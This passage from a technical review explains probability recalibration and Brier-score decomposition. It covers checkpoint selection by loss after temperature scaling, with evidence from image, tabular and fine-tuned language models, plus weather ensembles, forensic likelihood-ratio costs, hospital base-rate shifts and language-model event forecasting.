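The extra computation is small. The log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so thirty halvings of an interval are enough to find the point where its slope is zero. If the network classifies every validation case correctly, the best 1/T is infinite, so Berta and colleagues mix the recalibrated probabilities with the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n validation cases.

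The procedure uses the same validation cases to fit the temperatures, choose the epoch and recalibrate at the end. The recorded loss therefore underestimates the loss on new cases, and a developer needs a separate test set to estimate it.

### Image classifiers

Berta and colleagues trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs, and they held out 10% of the training images for validation. They compared four rules for choosing which epoch's network to keep, and applied temperature scaling to each chosen network. The table gives the average log loss on test images.

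| Network and dataset | Lowest log loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest Brier score | Lowest log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 1.014 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.803 | 0.771 |
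| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.109 |

Choosing the model by its loss after scaling lowered the test loss by 0 to 4% compared with ordinary early stopping. The 95% intervals for the two rules overlap on every dataset except CIFAR-100.

The gains on the two CIFAR datasets seem to be of different kinds. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% and its Brier score fell by about 8%, so the chosen network distinguished the classes better. On CIFAR-100, the log loss fell by 3%, but accuracy and the Brier score hardly changed. The expected calibration error after temperature scaling fell from 0.019 to 0.016, so part of the gain may come from choosing an epoch at which a single temperature corrects miscalibration more fully.

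The validation Brier score was a good substitute on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and it can be computed without fitting a temperature. On CIFAR-100 it did no better than the raw log loss. Berta and colleagues also found that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularization (penalties that keep a network's weights small) affect how calibration loss develops during training. In their opening illustration, where the two losses clearly diverge, they left out weight decay, a common form of regularization, to make the effect larger.

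### Tabular data

The tabular experiments cover 196 datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 cases each. The three classifiers are XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees), a plain neural network, and RealMLP (a neural network designed for tables). For each of five random splits, Berta and colleagues trained 30 versions with random settings and used each rule to choose both the version and the epoch.

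The main comparison uses the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases. On most of them, choosing a model by its loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping, even when both chosen models were temperature-scaled. The largest increases in test loss were much smaller than the largest decreases. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss. Choosing by loss after scaling sometimes even gave better test accuracy than choosing by accuracy, probably because validation accuracy is noisy.

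On average, training stopped earliest when the rule used the raw log loss, later when it used the raw Brier score, and later still when it used either loss after scaling.

On smaller datasets the results were so noisy that neither rule was clearly ahead. The advantage became visible at about 10,000 cases, which leaves 1,600 for validation. A dataset of 1,000 cases leaves only 160. XGBoost ran for 1,000 steps in each of 30 versions, so those 160 cases are used to choose among 30,000 models, and chance strongly affects the choice under any rule.

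### A model with a length and a direction

Berta and colleagues also analyze a case simple enough to calculate, with two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear classifier multiplies the features by a weight vector w to get a raw output z, and its score is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function.

The outputs are then normal too, with mean m for positive cases, mean −m for negative ones, and the same standard deviation v for both. Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of a case with output z:

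2mz/v² = (a/v) · z, where a = 2m/v

The classifier reports log-odds of z, so it is calibrated exactly when v = a. Berta and colleagues call v the confidence level and a the expertise level. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If m = 3 and v = 3, then a = 2 and the error rate is 16%. A case with z = 3 gets a score of 0.95, but its true probability is 0.88 (log-odds of 2). Dividing every output by 1.5 corrects all the scores. Doubling the weights makes m and v both 6, which leaves the expertise level at 2 but raises the required temperature to 3. The length of w therefore affects only the calibration loss, which temperature scaling removes completely by changing that length. The refinement loss depends only on the direction of w.

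To see how the two losses move during learning, Berta and colleagues vary the penalty λ on the length of w in logistic regression from strong to weak. They derive formulas for very large datasets with a fixed ratio of features to cases. Their worked case has half as many features as cases and a lowest possible error rate of 10%. The formulas closely matched 50 simulations with 2,000 cases each. Choosing λ by refinement loss lowered the log loss after scaling by 2%. Across other ratios, difficulties and feature distributions, the gain reached 25% where the two losses had their minima at very different values of λ.

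Whether calibration loss or refinement loss reaches its minimum first depends on the features. When most features are about equally informative, calibration loss does so in almost all cases, as in image classification. When a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, which Berta and colleagues think may be the case in genomics, refinement loss does, and it is then better to stop before the total loss is lowest.

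The gains in this model can't be negative, because a single temperature removes all the calibration loss and the rule uses the exact refinement loss. The calculation is informative about the size of the gain. The measured gains of 0 to 4% on images are much closer to the worked case than to the 25%.

### Rankings that reverse after recalibration

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) had already reported, in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, many pairs of models in which the worse one becomes the better one after processing. They study three kinds of processing: temperature scaling, averaging a network's weights over training epochs, and averaging the outputs of several training runs. Only temperature scaling is a recalibration map. The two kinds of averaging produce a new classifier, which may have a lower refinement loss.

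In their most striking case, Ranjan and colleagues applied all three kinds of processing to networks trained to recognize 62 types of land use in satellite images. The raw validation loss was lowest at epoch 2, where the test loss was 1.58. By epoch 50 the raw loss had risen to 2.83. After processing, however, the networks from epoch 50 had a loss of 1.31, and those from epoch 2 had a loss of 1.49. They also chose epochs by error rate instead of loss. Choosing by the error rate after processing gave a final error rate of 34.9%, compared with 38.0% when they chose by the raw error rate. Since temperature scaling of a single network leaves its error rate unchanged, the averaging must have contributed much of this gain.

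Temperature scaling alone also reversed rankings. On the same images, Ranjan and colleagues compared two learning-rate schedules after 50 epochs, and the schedule with the lower test loss before scaling had the higher test loss after it.

They trace the reversals to noisy labels. A network that has memorized a wrong label can lower its training loss by becoming more confident in it, which hurts on similar new cases. To test this, they used versions of CIFAR-10 with different shares of wrong labels, and compared choosing the epoch by raw loss with choosing it after weight averaging and temperature scaling:

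| Share of wrong labels | Test loss, epoch chosen by raw loss | Test loss, epoch chosen after processing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0% | 0.269 | 0.270 | 0% |
| 9% | 0.663 | 0.585 | −12% |
| 17% | 0.968 | 0.907 | −6% |
| 40% | 1.483 | 1.443 | −3% |

The relative gain shrinks at high noise, presumably because more of the loss is irreducible. On five prediction tasks from US census data, the loss improved by less than 1%. Ranjan and colleagues expect no reversal when labels are clean, regularization is heavy or there is plenty of data, since the raw loss then keeps improving with training.

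An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, and the average can be underconfident even when each network is calibrated. The best stopping point for one member therefore need not be the best for the ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) tested this on image, graph, tabular and text classification in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. Stopping all members when the ensemble's loss stopped improving, and fitting one temperature to the ensemble, generally matched or beat tuning each member separately, though the benefit varied a lot between tasks. This supports selecting by the loss of the system one will use, although they didn't recalibrate the ensemble before measuring the loss that decided when to stop.

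### Fine-tuned language models

Large language models trained in a single pass over their data tend to be roughly calibrated, but fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on 8,850 chat conversations for six epochs, in eight separate runs. Weight averaging and temperature scaling reversed which of epochs 1 and 2 had the lower loss. Choosing the epoch by its loss after these steps cut the share of wrongly predicted next tokens (words or parts of words) from 30.8% to 29.7%.

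More recent experiments show that, as expected, choosing a model by raw validation loss can mean stopping training too early. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a 2026 paper on training language-model agents from a stronger model's examples, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs. But the share of tasks that the agents completed kept rising, and the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) always came from epoch 3 or later.

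Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of this failure on accuracy over 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics problems. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 1.32. In 60 of the mathematics runs, enlarging the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples made selection by raw loss only 0.05 points better, which is within the margin of error. The problem in those runs seems to be raw loss itself, since the extra data reduced the noise without helping much.

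Selecting checkpoints by the accuracy of their generated answers beat selecting by loss by 0.71 points, but it beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Twelve new runs on common-sense questions showed the same pattern. To be useful, a rule based on recalibrated loss would also have to beat keeping the last checkpoint, and these results suggest that any gain would be small.

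Neither of these 2026 papers compares checkpoints by their loss after temperature scaling, so they give evidence of the problem but don't test this solution. The solution may also suit language models less well, because the validation loss scores each token of a reference answer, while the user cares whether the final answer is right or the task gets done. The checkpoint with the lowest refinement loss on tokens might not give the most correct answers. And if the model always picks its most probable next token, as it did in Chang and colleagues' tests, a temperature can't change any answer. Recalibration could then help only by changing which checkpoint is chosen.

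### Small validation sets and the single temperature

The recorded loss can mislead in two ways. The temperature may overfit the validation cases, and a single temperature may leave calibration loss behind.

Overfitting the temperature is a minor problem. By a standard approximation, fitting k parameters to n cases lowers the measured log loss by about k/(2n). For one temperature, that is 0.003 with 160 cases and 0.0003 with 1,600. The reduction is about the same at every epoch, so it mostly cancels when we compare epochs. This fits the results of Berta and colleagues, who repeated their tabular experiments with five-fold cross-validation and did about as well as with the simpler method. They still warn that their rule can be more sensitive than ordinary early stopping to overfitting on small validation sets, and suggest using cross-validation, ensembles or regularized maps there.

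The second problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that a single temperature is the best map in the Gaussian model only because the classes are balanced and centered. Otherwise the map also needs a constant, and with more than two classes it needs matrix scaling, which multiplies the vector of raw outputs by a fitted matrix and adds a constant for each class.

The running example shows how this can lead to the wrong choice. Its Brier score was 0.160, and the best temperature lowered it only to 0.1598, although a better map reaches 0.138. Suppose another epoch gives perfectly calibrated scores with a Brier score of 0.150. A developer who compares the two epochs after temperature scaling would keep the second. That is the right choice if the final model will also use temperature scaling, but with the better map the first epoch would have reached a Brier score 0.012 lower. The map used to compare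 epochs should therefore be the same as the final one.

More flexible recalibration maps do not always help. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, about twice the number of validation images that Berta and colleagues had for CIFAR-100. For two classes, isotonic regression can fit any order-preserving map, but it gave a considerably higher log loss than temperature scaling when Berta and colleagues recalibrated XGBoost models.

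In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) regularize matrix scaling with penalties adapted to the number of cases and classes, and report substantial gains over the usual temperature and matrix scaling. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that carefully regularized matrix scaling can be competitive with temperature scaling. The later CalArena benchmark, by Berta and colleagues, favors the stronger claim. The structured version had the best average rank of all multiclass maps, while matrix scaling without regularization barely improved on a single temperature.

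On CalArena's multiclass image tasks, the structured map beat about 95% of its competitors on average, while the unrecalibrated scores beat fewer than 20%. On two-class tasks with older tabular models, the best maps won only about 60% of comparisons, and the unrecalibrated scores won about 50%. A trial recalibration at every epoch is therefore more likely to matter for image networks than for such tabular models. However, CalArena tests maps on finished classifiers, so its results don't show whether using a regularized richer map would also lead to better choices of epoch than using a temperature.

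## Observed forecasts: weather, voice comparison, medicine and language models

Most of the experiments above fitted and tested recalibration maps on cases from the same dataset. In practice, the cases available for fitting a map are older than those it is applied to, or come from a different source.

### Rain at Niamey

Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble, and take the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with three others on the 92 days from July to September 2016. The others were a climatology built from past rainfall records, a statistically corrected version of the ensemble forecast, and a logistic regression that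 uses only recent rainfall at other places and no weather model.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration loss | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

Calibration loss makes up a quarter of the ensemble's Brier score and 8% to 9% of the others'. This loss makes the ensemble score worse than a constant forecast, which would score 0.244, although the ensemble sorts wet days from dry ones better than the climatology does. Most of the ensemble's probabilities were too high. It rained on 12.5% of the days when 9 to 20 of the 52 runs predicted rain, and on 48% of the days when 21 to 42 did.

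Isotonic regression fitted to these same 92 days would lower the ensemble's Brier score to 0.200, below the raw score of the logistic regression. The correction available to forecasters at the time lowered it only to 0.232, about half as much. That correction reduced calibration loss by 0.048 but also reduced resolution by 0.014.

Some of that shortfall comes from fitting the isotonic map to so few days. The formula given earlier for scores that carry no information gives a resolution of about 0.011 on 92 days. The small differences between the climatology and the corrected ensemble therefore mean little, but the ensemble's calibration loss is three times as large as any other forecast's.

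### Maps fitted on past years

Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation*, tested recalibration of the ECMWF ensemble's rain probabilities using only past data, as a weather service would have to. For each year from 2011 to 2019, they fitted an isotonic map to data from earlier years, back to December 2006, and applied it to that year's forecasts. They fitted a separate map for each one-degree grid box on land between the equator and 18° N.

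Averaged over the region, the raw ensemble had the highest calibration loss of all the methods compared, and recalibration removed most of it. In the July–September rainy season, the raw ensemble did much worse than a monthly climatology along the Guinea Coast, and recalibration corrected this. But recalibration made the forecasts worse around the highlands of Guinea and Sierra Leone and in westernmost Ethiopia. From Nigeria to South Sudan, the recalibrated forecasts were still slightly worse than climatology.

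Walz and colleagues don't explain why the maps made forecasts worse in some places. One possible cause is that ECMWF often changes its models. The raw ensemble's forecasts of rainfall amounts improved after 2014, so a map fitted mainly to older versions may correct errors that the newer version no longer makes.

Recalibration also couldn't add information that the ensemble lacked. A neural network trained on rainfall maps from the previous three days was about as well calibrated as the recalibrated ensemble, but it had much higher resolution. The network's Brier score was up to 40% lower than climatology's in some places.

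### Weather models compared after recalibration

Weather services normally correct a physical model's output before they publish it. Machine-learned models often train on squared error, so comparing raw squared errors favors them. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares weather models by the loss that remains after recalibration. The loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores of the forecasts "the value will be at most t" over all thresholds t. To recalibrate each model, the paper fits the best order-preserving map from the model's single predicted value to a probability distribution.

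In a simulation, this measure did not distinguish between four artificial models whose root mean squared errors ran from 7.58 to 12.46. One model reported the state of the weather itself, and the others reported the mean, the median or the 90th percentile of the outcome given that state. After recalibration, all four had a CRPS of 3.52, because each output is an increasing function of the others and so carries the same information.

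On WeatherBench 2, a standard collection of forecasts and observations, the machine-learned model GraphCast also scored better than ECMWF's high-resolution physical model by this measure. Gneiting and colleagues fitted the maps to the evaluation data, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. But weather services use more elaborate corrections than a single map, which has the opposite effect. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled, since the physical model's recalibrated score was very close to the actual score of ECMWF's operational ensemble.

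Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, applied the same idea to rain over Africa, but held out two years at a time between 2020 and 2025. They compared three machine-learned models, GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physical ensemble. After recalibration, the machine-learned models typically had a CRPS about 5% lower than the ensemble's.

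The models' measured skill depended on which rainfall record was used to check them. Against IMERG, a satellite-based record, the machine-learned models clearly beat the physical one across the continent. Against another record, CHIRPS, every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology even after recalibration. Nath and colleagues attribute most of this to dry areas, where CHIRPS is built to record no rain if the long-term average is zero. They fitted one recalibration map per climate zone, and warn that this is least safe where the climate changes sharply over short distances, as in the Ethiopian Highlands.

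A full split of the Brier score for a machine-learned ensemble comes from Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*. They compared AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble, with the Met Office's high-resolution physical ensemble for the UK. The forecasts were for temperatures at 130 sites from November 2024 to January 2025. For three thresholds, near the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of observed temperature, they found:

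- The resolution of both ensembles fell as the forecast reached further ahead, while calibration loss showed no clear trend.
- The physical ensemble had the higher resolution for the first days. The machine-learned one overtook it on day five at the middle threshold and on day four at the upper one.
- A weighted average of the two, with 80% on the better one, had higher resolution than either at every threshold and lead time. Its calibration loss was only about as low as that of the better ensemble.

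So the gain from blending came mostly from resolution. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also corrected the machine-learned ensemble and the Met Office's global ensemble, using a separate map for each site, fitted only on data from October 2024. Both ensembles improved at all lead times over the following three months, by similar amounts. Here the maps still worked after the season changed, at the sites where they had been fitted. Correcting the blended average again helped further, because an average of calibrated forecasts is not necessarily calibrated.

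### Voice comparison and the log-likelihood-ratio cost

A forensic expert who compares two recordings can't say how probable it is that the same person is speaking in both, because that also depends on the other evidence in the case. The expert can give a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the observed similarity is if the speaker is the same than if the speakers differ. In principle, a court multiplies its prior odds by the LR.

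Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed a cost for systems that output such ratios, now called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C_llr = ½ · [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

The penalty for a likelihood ratio of 100 is 0.014 if the speaker is the same and 6.7 if not. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way, and its log-likelihood-ratio cost is 1. If the cost is above 1, the court would do better without the system.

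The formula is a form of log loss. At even prior odds, a likelihood ratio of LR gives the same-speaker hypothesis a probability of LR/(1 + LR), whose negative base-2 logarithm is log₂(1 + 1/LR). *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes the formula as a cross-entropy at even prior odds and notes that it can be decomposed like any other proper scoring rule.

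To make the split, one fits an isotonic map to the evaluation pairs and recomputes the cost. The result is the lowest cost that any order-preserving map could reach on those pairs, C_llr^min, and

C_llr^cal = C_llr − C_llr^min

*Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* gives calibration loss as the loss of the raw output minus the loss after recalibration, both under the same proper scoring rule. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) uses the same subtraction for evidence about what a phone's owner was doing. The result has the same biases as any isotonic estimate fitted to the evaluation cases.

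The formula averages each kind of pair separately and weights the two averages equally, so the uncertainty is always 1, whether same-speaker pairs make up 1% of a test set or half of it. This makes the cost easier to compare across test sets than the Brier score, although one set of recordings may still be harder than another.

There is no agreed standard for a good log likelihood ratio cost. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems that output likelihood ratios. They found that use of the cost varied greatly between fields and that DNA analysis didn't use it at all.

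In some fields, calibration loss is most of the total loss. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites a system for matching glass fragments by their chemical composition. A newer method cut its total loss from about 1 to 0.15, and 70% of the remaining loss was calibration loss, so ideal recalibration would leave about 0.045. The paper suggests that the method assumes normally distributed data when the data are not normal, and that training directly on the total loss would help. For speaker comparison, it cites a drop in total loss from 0.189 to 0.163 for male speakers under matched recording conditions. The far larger drop that Ferrer and Ramos measured for forensic voice comparison came from a system with very poor raw scores.

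Detectors of fake speech show what happens to a map when the recordings change. *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for building such detectors, fitted a logistic recalibration map on the development part of ASVspoof5, a collection of real and faked speech, and then applied it to the separate evaluation part. The costs were:

| Detector | Development, raw | Development, recalibrated | Evaluation, raw | Evaluation, recalibrated |
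|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.143 | 0.538 | 5.919 | 0.914 |
| SSL-MHFA | 0.403 | 0.076 | 1.279 | 0.564 |

On the evaluation recordings, both raw detectors had costs above 1, which is worse than having no detector, and recalibration brought both below 1. For SSL-MHFA, the recalibration map removed 81% of the cost on the development recordings used to fit it but only 56% on the evaluation recordings. The remaining evaluation cost of 0.564 is more than seven times the remaining development cost.

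Some of that may be refinement loss, since the new fakes may be harder to recognize, and *WeDefense* doesn't report the minimum cost in this comparison. It warns that overfitting, or a mismatch between training and test data, often destroys calibration in practice. Some raw outputs need a calibration map in any case. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes a fake-speech detector whose outputs have an arbitrary scale, so they can't serve as likelihood ratios until they are rescaled.

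### A risk model at a second hospital

A medical risk model has the same problem when a second hospital adopts it. The following numbers are invented to isolate the effect of a different base rate.

Suppose a model used at two hospitals gives a high score to 75% of patients who have a disease and 25% of those who don't, and a low score to the rest. At the first hospital, 25% of patients have the disease. A recalibration map fitted there changes the high score to 0.5 and the low score to 0.1, matching the observed frequencies. At the second hospital, only 10% of patients have the disease, so it is present in 25% of those with high scores and 3.6% of those with low scores.

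| | First hospital | Second hospital, old map | Second hospital, new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.25 and 0.036 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.188 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The model's Brier score falls from 0.150 at the first hospital to 0.102 at the second only because the uncertainty term is lower there. Compared with a constant forecast of the base rate, the model's score is 0.038 lower at the first hospital but 0.012 higher at the second. A new recalibration map brings the second hospital's score to 0.010 below that of the constant forecast.

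In this case, the second hospital needs to know only its own base rate to correct the scores, as in the multiplicative shift of Kull and Flach. The odds of disease are 1 to 3 at the first hospital and 1 to 9 at the second, so dividing the odds of every score by 3 turns 0.5 into 0.25 and 0.1 into 0.036.

The shortcut fails if the patients differ in other ways. Suppose the healthy patients at the second hospital are older, so that 40% of them get a high score instead of 25%. The frequency of disease among high scores is then 17%, and the adjusted score of 0.25 is still too high. Correcting the score requires outcomes from the second hospital's own patients. The calibration loss measured at the first hospital was zero after recalibration, so it would not have revealed the error.

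### Language models forecasting real events

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for the probability that each event would happen. The models received only the questions and couldn't search the web. The table covers the questions resolved on or after June 30, 2025.

| Model | Questions | Brier score | Constant base-rate forecast | Gain over constant |
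|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,502 | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,502 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 |

The last column is resolution minus calibration loss. For Qwen2.5-7B it is −0.018, and since resolution can't be negative, the model's calibration loss is at least 0.018. Replacing all its forecasts with the base rate would lower its Brier score by the same amount, 0.018.

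Li and colleagues give the separate terms only for "Opus", without a version number. The Brier score on the later questions, 0.193, is closest to that of Opus 4.6. They compare questions resolved by the end of 2024, whose answers could be in the training data, with the later ones:

| Term | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Calibration loss | 0.023 | 0.012 |
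| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |

The model's Brier score improved on the later questions, but by less than the 0.018 drop in uncertainty. Its advantage over a constant forecast therefore shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022. Its resolution fell and its calibration improved, though the 95% intervals for the two periods overlap for both terms.

Calibration loss was 11% of the Brier score on the earlier questions and 6% on the later ones. Even ideal recalibration would therefore lower the later score only to 0.181, because the model mainly lacked information about which events would happen. A recalibration map fitted on the earlier questions might also have overcorrected the later forecasts, since the model's calibration errors had been larger on the earlier questions.

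The labels "before" and "after" training are also imprecise. Li and colleagues list training cutoffs of July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so these models could have seen the answers to some of the later questions. Stronger models have appeared since, and a model with web search would have more information.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the topic of a question matters much more than the choice among the Claude models. They base this on raw Brier scores across topics. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on 34 geopolitics questions and 0.205 on 243 sports questions. If one answer is much more common in geopolitics than in sports, uncertainty alone could produce much of that gap. Comparing models on the same questions is sounder. Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the geopolitics questions, much worse than Opus 4.1, though 34 questions is a small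 sample.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the terms only within each of their datasets, because the share of answerable questions differs between them. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, compares each agent with the market price on the same events. If the price was 0.60, the agent said 0.80 and the event happened, the agent's Brier score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so the agent leads by 0.12. Over many events, the uncertainty is the same for both and cancels:

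agent's lead = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's calibration loss − agent's calibration loss)

An agent can therefore beat the market either by sorting events better or just by correcting a bias in the prices, and the formula separates the two.

Researchers also split the Brier score into components for language models' judgments about their own answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asks models to rate themselves on several dimensions, such as the effort a task took, and tests how well each rating predicts whether the answer was right. The paper leaves the uncertainty term out of its comparisons because it is the same for all of a model's ratings on the same tasks.

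The ratings aren't probabilities, so *Beyond Confidence* rescales each kind of rating to run from 0 to 1 before computing the terms. The calibration loss then depends on the rescaling. If a model only ever rates itself 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, those ratings become 0, 0.5 and 1, and a 7 counts as a forecast of certain failure even if most answers rated 7 are correct. Resolution depends on how the ratings group the answers, so it is the safer term for choosing which rating to use. A recalibration map can then convert the chosen rating into probabilities.
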